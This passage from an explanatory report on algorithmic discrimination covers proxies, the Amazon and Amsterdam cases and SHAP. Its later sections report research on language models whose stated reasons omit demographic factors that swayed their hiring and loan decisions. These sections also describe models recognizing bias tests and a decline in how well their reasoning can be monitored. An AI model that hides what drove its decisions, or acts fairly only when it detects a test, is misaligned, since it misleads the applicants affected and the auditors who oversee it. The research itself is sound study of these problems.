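Part of it came from the error that pulse oximeters make on darker skin. Models that used their readings reached 0.72, compared with 0.60 for models that used oxygen measured directly from an artery. But a model using only oxygen and blood pressure measurements taken inside the artery still reached 0.64. The researchers could not say why. It may be because doctors choose different kinds of patients in each group for this more invasive monitoring.

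X-rays reveal race far more clearly than vital signs do. Judy Gichoya, a radiologist who also worked on the vital signs study, led the earlier *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022). Models identified patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99, although radiologists cannot do this by eye. Body mass index, a plausible explanation, predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55 by itself. The models could still identify race after the researchers blurred, cropped or filtered the images, so the researchers could not find a single feature to remove.

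The two studies undermine the assurance that a model cannot discriminate by race because it was not given anyone's race. However, neither study shows that a diagnostic model uses race when it makes a diagnosis. The heart model that Noseworthy and colleagues tested worked about equally well for every group, although ECGs also contain information about race.

### Amazon's CV-screening tool

Amazon's engineers found some of the proxies in their own hiring program by inspecting it. Jeffrey Dastin reported the case for Reuters in 2018, citing people who knew the project. From 2014, a team at the company built software that rated job applicants from one to five stars. It learned from CVs sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men.

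By 2015, the team had realized that the software was biased against women when rating candidates for technical jobs. It marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often on male engineers' CVs.

Amazon edited the program to treat the suspect terms neutrally, but couldn't be sure it would not sort candidates by sex in other ways. The software had learned to recognize some 50,000 terms. A penalty on "women's" is obviously biased, but detecting bias in the treatment of "executed" requires counting how often men and women use the word. The company disbanded the team by early 2017. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.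 There is therefore no count of women who lost a job because of it.

### When a proxy is also a sound predictor

Removing every proxy would leave many models with nothing to learn from. A model that predicts which patients will deteriorate, like doctors themselves, needs vital signs for patients of every race. Velichkovska and colleagues therefore consider removing them impossible. They suggest instead recording race or ethnicity and using it to check the model for bias.

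One way to judge a proxy is to check whether it still predicts the outcome among people of the same group. In the invented city, the postcode fails this test. Officials labelled 30% of minority applications suspicious in both the north and the south, so the postcode adds nothing to the prediction once the model has the applicant's ethnicity. Low blood oxygen passes because it is a warning sign in both Black and White patients. The flaw in pulse oximeters is a reason to use better sensors or correct the readings rather than to ignore oxygen.

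Many inputs fall between these two. In the income model that Begley and colleagues studied, marital status contributed more to accuracy than any other input, but also contributed much of the gap between men and women. When the researchers used one training method to cut such a gap from 10 percentage points to 1, accuracy fell from 84.7% to 83.3%. That loss seems modest, but removing a vital sign from a hospital's model might reduce accuracy far more.

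An input can pass the test and still lead to biased decisions, because it may accurately predict a bad label. In the American hospital software, past medical costs may well have predicted future costs within each racial group, but cost was the wrong thing to predict. The test also requires data on each person's group, so an agency that has deleted ethnicity from its files can't use the test to justify using postcodes.

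### What a feature-attribution explanation computes

Developers often try to explain a complex model with a *feature attribution*, which divides a score among the inputs that produced it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the best-known method, SHAP, which is based on a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a team's winnings among its players.

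SHAP starts from the model's average score and reveals a person's inputs one at a time, recording how much the expected score changes at each step. The order can matter, so the method averages over every possible order. Write *v*(*S*) for the expected score when only the inputs in the set *S* are known. The contribution of input *i* is then the average, over all orders, of

*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*),

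where *S* contains the inputs revealed before *i*.

Suppose a model's average score is 0.14, and it gives a score of 0.30 to an applicant who lives in the north and missed an appointment. The expected score would be 0.22 given only her district and 0.18 given only the missed appointment.

| Order | Added by district | Added by missed appointment |
|---|---|---|
| District first | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Appointment first | 0.12 | 0.04 |
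| Average (SHAP) | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The two contributions add up to 0.16, exactly the difference between her score and the average. Lundberg and Lee proved that only this way of dividing up a score has that property and two others. The first is that a missing input gets no credit. The second is that an input's credit never falls if the model changes so that, whatever the other inputs are, the input matters at least as much as before. With many inputs there are too many combinations to calculate, so software estimates the contributions.

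This answers the applicant's question, "Why is my score above average?", but it doesn't show how the model treats different groups. In the city whose model uses only postcodes, SHAP gives every applicant in the north, minority or majority, the same correct explanation, that the postcode added 0.11. This doesn't show that the model flags 75% of one group and 6.25% of the other. SHAP also doesn't compare scores with true outcomes, so it can't show whose flags were wrong.

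Ethnicity gets no credit in this example because the model never receives it. The result can also mislead if a model receives both ethnicity and postcode. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that SHAP then spreads the credit over the trait and its proxies. This may describe the model accurately while obscuring where the discrimination comes from. An owner can also make explanations misleading to hide bias.

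Begley and colleagues proposed applying Shapley's formula to the gap between two groups' average scores instead of to one person's score. The contributions then add up to the whole gap, so when the model without sex as an input relied more on marital status, that feature's contribution grew and the total barely changed. To do this, an auditor must know each person's group and decide which gap to explain, a choice that *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) calls a matter of ethical values.

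Ordinary SHAP can still suggest where to look for bias. Velichkovska and colleagues used it to find that pulse oximeter readings revealed the most about a patient's race, then checked this by training separate models with and without those readings.

### Do explanations help people notice bias?

Agencies usually give explanations to officials and applicants, who can't run such tests. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied how 350 people without special training used explanations. Participants judged whether applicants for small loans would repay on time, with advice from a model biased against women. Some participants saw profiles that listed the applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university instead, and the model marked down graduates of women's colleges. Some participants also saw a chart of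 how much each input had raised or lowered the prediction.

The chart helped people recognize the bias when it listed gender, but not when it listed the university. In both versions, people who saw the chart approved fewer women than people who did not. This may be partly because the chart gave people reasons to accept the model's advice. Participants who saw the university counted against an applicant wrote that the applicant "didn't go to a good college".

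Halfway through, the researchers told participants that the model approved women at about 65% of the rate for men. They also told some participants in the university version which colleges mostly women attend. Among people in that version who had charts, this raised both awareness of the bias and the approval rate for women relative to men. But it only offset the effect of the charts, so people with both the charts and the warnings made decisions no more equal than people with neither. One participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

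These results concern approval rates, and the researchers built the data so that women repaid on time less often, to imitate biased records. The charts made people's decisions more accurate, as measured against those records. As with label bias elsewhere, this leaves open whether people should have followed the records.

Giving people more information about a model can make them less likely to notice its bias. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, showed 83 people a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was 93.7% accurate, slightly worse than predicting that everyone would pass. Participants who received a large amount of accurate information that had no bearing on fairness agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with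 69.5% for the others. Of the 28 people who received the least information, 12 mentioned a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in the groups that received more. No participant fully worked out what the model was doing.

People may not read the explanations they are given. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) assumed that participants in its experiments would study every explanation in detail, but the data showed that they did not always do so.

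A more promising idea is to show people the bias itself. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people without legal training to make parole decisions about invented prisoners. Participants made decisions without AI, with simulated AI advice, and with advice plus a chart of how biased the AI supposedly was. The average gap between their false positive rates for Black and white prisoners was 39.6 percentage points without AI, 19.8 with advice, and 17.0 with advice and the chart.

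The design of the experiment makes this result hard to trust. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, so they judged only two, four and eight prisoners of each race who would not reoffend. Someone who wrongly denied parole 40% of the time, regardless of race, would by chance show average gaps between races of about 36, 27 and 19 percentage points. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the different numbers of decisions would not matter significantly, but chance alone could produce most of the decline they found. Testing the idea properly would require the same number of decisions in each condition.

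### Why Amsterdam built a readable model

Amsterdam had much better resources for finding bias than the participants in these experiments had. When someone there applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and may send it to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, said that in such cases the city had "wrongly harassed people".

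In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworkers' initial screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more of the faulty applications. It also expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection, since people who receive too much welfare have to pay it back. Officials knew about the scandals over childcare benefits and wanted to show that a city could do better.

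They chose an *explainable boosting machine*. This model learns a separate curve for each input, showing how the score changes as the input rises or falls, and adds up the values from these curves. An official can therefore see how much each input contributed. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model with 15 inputs and a threshold of 0.56. The inputs included earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. None was a protected trait such as sex or nationality, and the developers also tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

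The city consulted its data protection officer, an independent privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved. The Participation Council, a 15-member body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, did not approve. Its criticism led the city to drop some inputs, including age, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project. It argued that screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

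### What the readable model did not show

The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. Officials had labelled more than 50% of them worth investigating, but in practice caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Without the base-rate correction or a higher threshold, the model was likely to flag too many people. The labels were also unreliable, since the city admitted that they depended on officials' subjective judgment.

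The city tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts checked the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% |
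| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

Among applicants with nothing to investigate, non-Dutch applicants were flagged about 1.7 times as often as Dutch applicants. Yet flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often. The published rates imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in this data were worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones, and this difference puts the two measures in conflict.

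The city chose to equalize the third measure, wrong flags as a share of all applicants. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation is a burden that groups should bear equally. They considered the false discovery rate too narrowly focused on efficiency. By their chosen measure, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag an applicant with a non-Western nationality as one with a Western nationality.

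Nobody could have read these numbers off the 15 curves. A curve for assets shows how the score changes with a person's savings, but not how savings differ between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants or which applicants had made mistakes. The city found the bias with an outcome test. It ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they tended to err in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

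### Reweighting and the pilot

To correct the bias by nationality, the developers gave some training cases more influence than others. Suppose the data contains 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them with that label (invented figures). The developers can count the cases as follows:

| | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
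| Western, worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts the label. An input that was useful only as a stand-in for nationality no longer helps the model, while one that predicts the label within each group keeps some value. The weights correct the data if the original difference between groups came from prejudiced officials or skewed selection. If the groups' risks really differed, the weights make the model underestimate one group's risk and overestimate the other's.

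Reweighting seemed to work on the earlier applications. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost equal shares of wrong flags, but the gap in false discovery rates grew, as did the disadvantage of full-time parents, whom the city had not included in its bias analysis. In internal tests, the model picked out applications worth investigating 20% more accurately than caseworkers did. In its entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, the city told the public that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

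In the spring and summer of 2023, the city used the model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also sent more people for investigation than intended and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

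The low threshold probably explains the excess of flags, but nobody has established why the bias changed direction. With so few applications, a gap of 22% could partly be chance. The new applicants may also have differed from the earlier ones, or officials may have judged them differently. The reweighted model showed almost no gap by nationality on one set of applications and a clear gap on the next, and someone reading its curves could not have told which to expect.

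Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 and later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Outsiders know all this because the city was unusually open. It gave Lighthouse Reports the model and its code but could not legally hand over applicants' records. *The Limits of Ethical AI* recounts how the reporters instead sent their tests to the city, whose staff ran them on the real records and returned the totals. Agencies that cite privacy as a reason for secrecy could do the same. But the reporters had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

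### Rival lessons from Amsterdam

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months to refine the model. His case is stronger than the pilot's results suggest, because ending the pilot sent applicants back to caseworkers whose errors the city had also found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, made this point, and Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, also objected to judging the model and the caseworkers by different standards. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

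Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated, and said the council had always maintained this. She and other advocates wanted the city to focus on benefit levels and paperwork. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, objected that the city council had heard of the project only after years of work. In her view, officials had followed careful procedures without asking politicians what kinds of profiling are acceptable.

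The digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart, who advised the city informally, opposed the model before the pilot. He warned that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women, or migrant women in particular neighbourhoods, worse off without anyone noticing. The increased disadvantage for parents supports his general point that correcting bias against one group can harm another. He also objects to using people's past behaviour to predict what they will do, and making the model more accurate would not resolve that objection.

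Amnesty International goes further in its 2026 report, calling on states to ban risk profiling in policing, migration and social security, even if a person makes the final decision. Amnesty argues that agencies have no reliable record of who commits fraud and use innocent mistakes as a substitute. It says that removing traits or postcodes fails because past discrimination affects so many other parts of people's lives. It also argues that a profile puts people under suspicion for resembling others, so they have already been treated unequally by the time an official reviews the case.

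Amnesty also claims that a simple correlation is not meaningful evidence of how likely a person or group is to break the rules. Amsterdam's figures don't support that claim. In the model's first test, 60% of flags on Dutch applicants were correct, compared with the 47% that random selection would have achieved. For non-Dutch applicants, the figures were 67% and 60%. An agency would still need to explain why such a small improvement justifies the difference in wrong flags. Amnesty argues more persuasively that finding more faulty applications than a random check does not by itself show that a system reduces fraud.

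In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, takes a position between Amnesty's and de Koning's. In a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, she concluded that statistical methods alone can't establish or prevent discrimination. She partly agrees with Amnesty, but thinks a well-built system should be possible in some cases. Since building and maintaining one properly is expensive, she suggests agencies might do better to prevent fraud in the first place.

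De Zwart proposed using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Such a model could also favour some groups over others, so the city would still need to test it. But a false positive would lead to an unnecessary offer of help rather than an investigation.

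## Language models whose stated reasons omit what influenced the decision

Amsterdam's readable model could show an official how much each of 15 inputs had added to a score. A *language model*, a system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, can give reasons in plain English, which seem easier to follow but may leave out the fact that decided its answer. For example, an employer can give Claude or ChatGPT a CV and a job description, ask whether to interview the candidate, and receive an answer with a paragraph of reasons.

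### Why the reasons are an output

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. For each one, it converts all the text so far into long lists of numbers called *activations*, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and computes a probability for every possible next word. The software picks a word, adds it to the text and starts again. A model's *stated reasoning*, which researchers call a chain of thought, is text the model writes in this way.

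A language model reads its own earlier words as it writes, so reasoning written before an answer can change the answer. On a hard problem, the model may need that reasoning to reach the right answer. But the reasoning need not mention everything that influenced it. When a model assesses a CV, for example, the candidate's first name can influence every word it writes, including which weakness it emphasizes.

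*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers can watch a model's written reasoning for signs that the model intends to misbehave, but warns that this method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. The method is better suited to catching a plan to cheat on a long task, which may take many steps that the model has to write down, than a slight preference for one group of loan applicants, which takes no steps.

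### Testing for a missing reason

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) defines an *unverbalized bias* as a factor that systematically shifts a model's decisions but that the model seldom cites as a justification. The paper presents an automated test for such factors that needs no access to the model's internals.

A separate language model first reads 30 applications and proposes attributes that might affect the decision, such as the applicant's sex or how formally they write. It does not have access to the tested model's answers. For each attribute, the software writes two versions of an application that are meant to differ only in that attribute. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed attributes because their versions also differed in other ways. The tested model then decides on both versions and gives its reasons.

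The researchers examine only pairs where the decision flips, because pairs that receive the same decision twice provide no evidence of influence. If the attribute has no effect, the flips should go in each direction about equally often. A sufficiently uneven split shows an effect, and the researchers require stronger evidence because they test many attributes at once. Another language model then reads the reasoning in the flipped pairs. If it finds the attribute cited in more than 30% of them, the researchers no longer count the bias as unverbalized.

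The researchers applied the test to seven models from 2025 on three tasks, using 1,336 job applications, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. To check that the test worked, they also instructed a model to favour certain applicants, sometimes openly and sometimes while hiding it. The test detected 85% of the hidden biases and never reported an open one as hidden.

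### One sentence about religion

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Its stated reason for the rejection was that the applicant's debt was too high relative to income, but it justified the approval on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. It did not give religion as a reason for either decision.

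Across all 2,500 pairs, the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 93 extra approvals. It cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped cases, far below the 30% limit.

The model didn't necessarily leave out its real reason in the other 87.6%, because answers can also flip by chance or because of small differences in wording. The p-value that Arcuschin and colleagues report implies that roughly 350 pairs flipped, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. If the 130 unfavourable flips were due to chance or wording, about 130 of the favourable ones probably were too. That leaves around 90 flips, or a quarter of the total, that religion would explain.

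Reasoning that cited religion exactly when it mattered would therefore have mentioned it in about a quarter of the flips. The actual rate was half that, so the model seems to have omitted a real influence in many cases. But fully accurate reasoning would also have fallen below the 30% limit. When an effect is small, the limit alone can't distinguish accurate reasoning from misleading reasoning.

The rule can also be too lenient. If a model writes that an attribute is "not a factor", the attribute counts as mentioned, even if it swayed the decision. In loan decisions, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast described applicants' demographics as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If such a statement is false, it misleads the reader more than silence would, but the test would not count the bias as unverbalized.

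Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean a systematic shift in decisions, and leave it to others to judge whether the shift is unfair. A lender has no good reason to weigh an applicant's religion. It is less clear whether it was unfair for QwQ-32B, a Chinese model, to favour job candidates with better Spanish by 4 points when the job description did not mention languages.

### Which applicants the models favoured

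The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points, and nearly all the demographic ones were the opposite of the discrimination people usually fear. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured candidates with names associated with Black Americans. Some models also favoured women or ethnic minorities for loans and university places. The researchers counted 22 gender results, all favouring women, and 21 results for race or ethnicity, all favouring the minority group.

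These tallies overstate the amount of independent evidence. The software often tested the same attribute in several ways, such as changing a pronoun in one test and a first name in another, and the researchers separately counted each version that passed. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 accounts for three of the gender results in hiring. For about a third of the detected biases, the 95% confidence interval for the effect size includes zero. The consistent direction across tasks and companies is still hard to attribute to chance. However, every hiring test used the same software engineering job, so the pattern might differ for nurses or chief executives.

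Models also varied in how openly they discussed demographics. GPT-4.1 mentioned one race-related attribute in 6% of its ordinary answers, while Grok mentioned it in 67.5%, sometimes guessing an applicant's ethnicity from their name. In admissions, Grok cited diversity as a reason to accept applicants. It had no unverbalized bias on that task, but Arcuschin and colleagues note that the underlying biases still existed.

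Training a model to reason at length did not make it more open about its biases in the loan task. QwQ-32B, which has had such training, had as many unverbalized biases as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a related model that has not, although the biases were not the same.

### Realistic prompts and other hiring tests

The hiring results confirm earlier work on the same CVs. Previous researchers had found that simply telling a model not to discriminate removed most bias from its decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, kept such instructions but made the prompts closer to what a real employer might write. They added the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or a demand to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Among models that had treated everyone about equally, interview rates now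 differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups. The models consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

Removing names from CVs did not fully solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous CVs. The college was either historically Black, such as Howard University, or predominantly white, such as Georgetown. This produced a racial gap in the models' decisions, but their reasoning justified those decisions on neutral-sounding grounds, so an employer who read it one candidate at a time would not have noticed the bias.

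In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested whether the preference for women extends to Japan, where women hold only about 11% of managerial posts. They put 60 CVs into the standard Japanese format and gave each one 12 male and 12 female first names. Five models scored the candidates from 1 to 10. Female names raised the score by 0.162 points on average, about a tenth of the usual spread in a model's scores. The effect was clear in four models but was not significant in the basic test for Meta's Llama 3.3.

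An instruction to ignore the candidate's name and gender did not significantly reduce the gap, but deleting the name removed nearly all of it. Deletion was almost certain to have this effect, because the male and female versions of each CV differed only in the name. Real CVs contain other clues, as the college experiment shows. The prompt also asked for the scores before the explanation, so the written reasons could not have affected the scores.

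Whether a model favors women or men can depend on the question. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV, but most of them offered women less pay. Asking the models for reasons did not reliably reduce the bias, but it made them much less likely to hire anyone.

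Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) found in *Silenced Biases* that standard fairness tests often count a model's refusal to answer sensitive questions as fair behaviour, and so miss unequal associations that remain inside the model.

### An audit that found no reliable demographic effect

The largest test of newer models, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found far less. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, to learn whether a test's format determines its result. In an earlier study of charitable aid, models had favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking them side by side.

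Vohra and Ravikiran gave language models 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, presented under 40 names that signalled race and sex. The models rated each profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four candidates. The researchers chose 36 comparisons between groups in advance. None showed a significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons, and the reversal between rating and ranking did not appear either.

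In hiring decisions, the models shortlisted Black applicants 0.2 percentage points less often than white applicants, with a confidence interval from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more. This rules out a gap of 3 points on those profiles. The models also gave Black applicants hiring ratings that were 0.047 points higher, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction.

The order in which candidates were listed, an arbitrary feature of the test, mattered about as much as their race or sex. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on the same measure. That difference could be due to chance, so the audit does not show that order mattered more.

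When the four candidates' applications differed only in name, the models ranked them as equal every time. When asked an open-ended question about the purpose of such a request, the models identified it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. But they also ranked candidates as equal whenever the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties do not prove that the models were concealing a racial preference. To get a usable result, the researchers had to disguise the test by varying the quality of the applications.

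Rewording the instructions seemed to shift the models' ratings against Black applicants by 0.32 points. The researchers then noticed that the Black names in that part of the test were on weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

### Why the findings differ

| | Clues to the group | Prompt | Stated reasoning | Largest or average effect |
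|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Names, colleges | Detailed, often selective | In some tests | Up to 12 points in interview rates |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Names, pronouns, added sentences | CV and job description, or application file | Always | Up to 6 points in acceptance rates |
| Hoffstedde and colleagues | First names | Invented Japanese employer | After the scores | 0.162 on a 10-point scale |
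| Vohra and Ravikiran | Names | Minimal | Mostly switched off | None significant after correction |

Differences in the prompts explain part of the disagreement. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, and Karvonen and Marks also found little bias until they added details about the employer. The two results are compatible, but the null result may not hold for a company that gives a model three paragraphs about its culture and asks for the top tenth of candidates.

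A test with too few profiles can also miss a bias. Suppose a model scores each CV out of 100, shortlists those that reach 50, and adds 2 points for a woman's name. The name changes the decision only for CVs that would otherwise score 48 or 49. A set of 12 may contain no such CVs, in which case the model will shortlist men and women equally despite the added points. A set of 1,336 will probably include some.

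The audit also used newer models, whose developers may have reduced the bias. These studies don't show whether they did, because Vohra and Ravikiran did not run the same test on the older models. Switching off stated reasoning is a less likely explanation. Karvonen and Marks found that reasoning tends to reduce bias, and when Vohra and Ravikiran turned it on for two models, the remaining preference in the ratings moved closer to zero. With reasoning off, the models gave no reasons to check, so the audit's main results can't show whether newer models accurately explain their decisions.

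Arcuschin and colleagues searched a wide range of attributes and reported the ones that passed, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran fixed a short list beforehand. A broad search is better at finding unsuspected preferences, such as the one for Spanish speakers, while a fixed list gives a fairer estimate of how large and common the familiar ones are.

Together, the studies are strong evidence that some models from 2024 and 2025 had modest demographic preferences that their stated reasons omitted. They don't establish that current models do the same, or that any real applicant lost a job or a loan as a result. They also show the limits of testing from outside. Anyone with an account can submit paired CVs to a commercial model, but an employer's instructions, which applicants don't see, can create or remove a gap. To test the system an employer uses, an auditor needs its exact prompt or permission to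 send paired applications through it.

### Skewed text, later training or the prompt?

Unrepresentative training text, the obvious explanation for these results, fits the lower pay that older models offered women but doesn't easily explain why those models were more likely to hire women. Amazon's program learned from CVs that came mostly from men and then marked women down. A language model that simply reproduced past hiring patterns would presumably do the same.

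Many researchers therefore suspect the later stages of training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's judgments of its answers, partly to discourage offensive or discriminatory answers. This training may overcorrect. Gerszberg and colleagues speculate that a model may overcompensate when a question seems likely to draw a biased answer. In the Japanese study, the Western commercial models tended to show stronger preferences than Llama and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. But the models also differ in many other ways, and Hoffstedde and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot establish a cause.

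Prompt context affects whether a preference appears, since Karvonen and Marks changed the context and kept the models the same. But a company description with no mention of race can only produce a racial preference by triggering something the model has already learned.

A researcher could separate the first two explanations by giving a model the same paired applications before and after its later training. If the preference appeared only afterwards, the later training would be responsible. Some developers release both versions, but those that sell access to their models usually offer only the finished one. To identify which examples caused the preference, the researcher would also need the training text, the human judgments and the instructions given to the people who made those judgments. She could then retrain a model without the suspect examples, much as researchers trained chest X-ray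 models on data with different proportions of women.

When developers don't disclose their training data, it is also unclear how much a good test result means. Experiments with fictitious CVs have been well known since 2004, and researchers publish many of their test materials. A model trained on these materials could treat names equally in a test that looks familiar and unequally elsewhere. This is a reasonable worry because models often recognize obvious tests, but outsiders cannot check it without knowing what was in the training data.

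### Newer models need to write less down

Stated reasoning may become a poorer guide to what influenced a decision as models improve. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

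OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) offers part of the explanation. Models that predict text better are also better at solving problems without writing out the steps, and some design changes also improve this ability. The researchers used indirect measures that they call imperfect, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their stated reasoning.

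This work is mainly about catching AI systems that take harmful actions and does not measure bias between groups, so its relevance to loans and hiring is indirect. Models could already decide a short application without much written reasoning, so the text may never have been a reliable safeguard there. The trend could extend this weakness to longer, more complicated cases, such as a disputed benefit claim with years of correspondence.

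Developers may be able to slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its final output. This training made reasoning easier to monitor in three models whose reasoning had become less informative. It is less clear that it would expose a bias the model leaves unstated. In the loan example, a paragraph about insurmountable debt leads the reader to expect a rejection, so it is highly informative about the output even though it doesn't mention religion.

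### Reading the activations instead

If a model's stated reasons are incomplete, researchers can look for the missing influence in its activations. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and sex. They ran a model on invented scenarios about people from two groups, averaged the activations for each group, and used the difference between the averages as the direction that represents the trait. While the model assessed real CVs, they shifted its activations along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. This cut the gaps in interview rates to less than 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to less than 1.

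The models were probably responding to race and not only to the colleges' prestige. The researchers had found the direction for race in scenarios unrelated to the college test, yet neutralizing it considerably reduced the gap between graduates of Black and white colleges. It also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge, by between 1% and 3.7% in one family of models and by less than 0.5% in others.

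*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer tool intended to translate a model's activations into sentences. One language model learns to describe a set of activations in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. A more accurate reconstruction means that the description contains more information about the activations. The descriptions revealed traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the model under study could infer them from context, and sometimes revealed that model's unstated beliefs.

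An auditor could use such a tool to learn that a model had inferred an applicant's sex from a CV without a name. She would still have to test whether the inference changed the decision, because a model doesn't necessarily use everything it can detect. A model that can detect race in an X-ray, for example, may not use it in a diagnosis. The tool's descriptions may also be unfaithful, because a language model writes them and the training does not directly reward faithfulness.

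Two leading research groups have scaled back their hopes of understanding models completely. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, made partly because more of a model's thinking now happens without appearing in its text. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring tools that inspect activations directly. The developer of a commercial model can use such tools, but a rejected applicant cannot, because they lack access to the activations.

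## What the law requires to be disclosed, tested and represented

A rejected applicant who suspects bias has to build her case without access to the system. She may want to know what data it was trained on, why it scored her as it did, and how its results for people like her compare with everyone else's. European law deals mainly with the data and the reasons. New York City makes employers publish the results of bias tests, and American courts decide when unequal results are unlawful.

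### "Sufficiently representative" data

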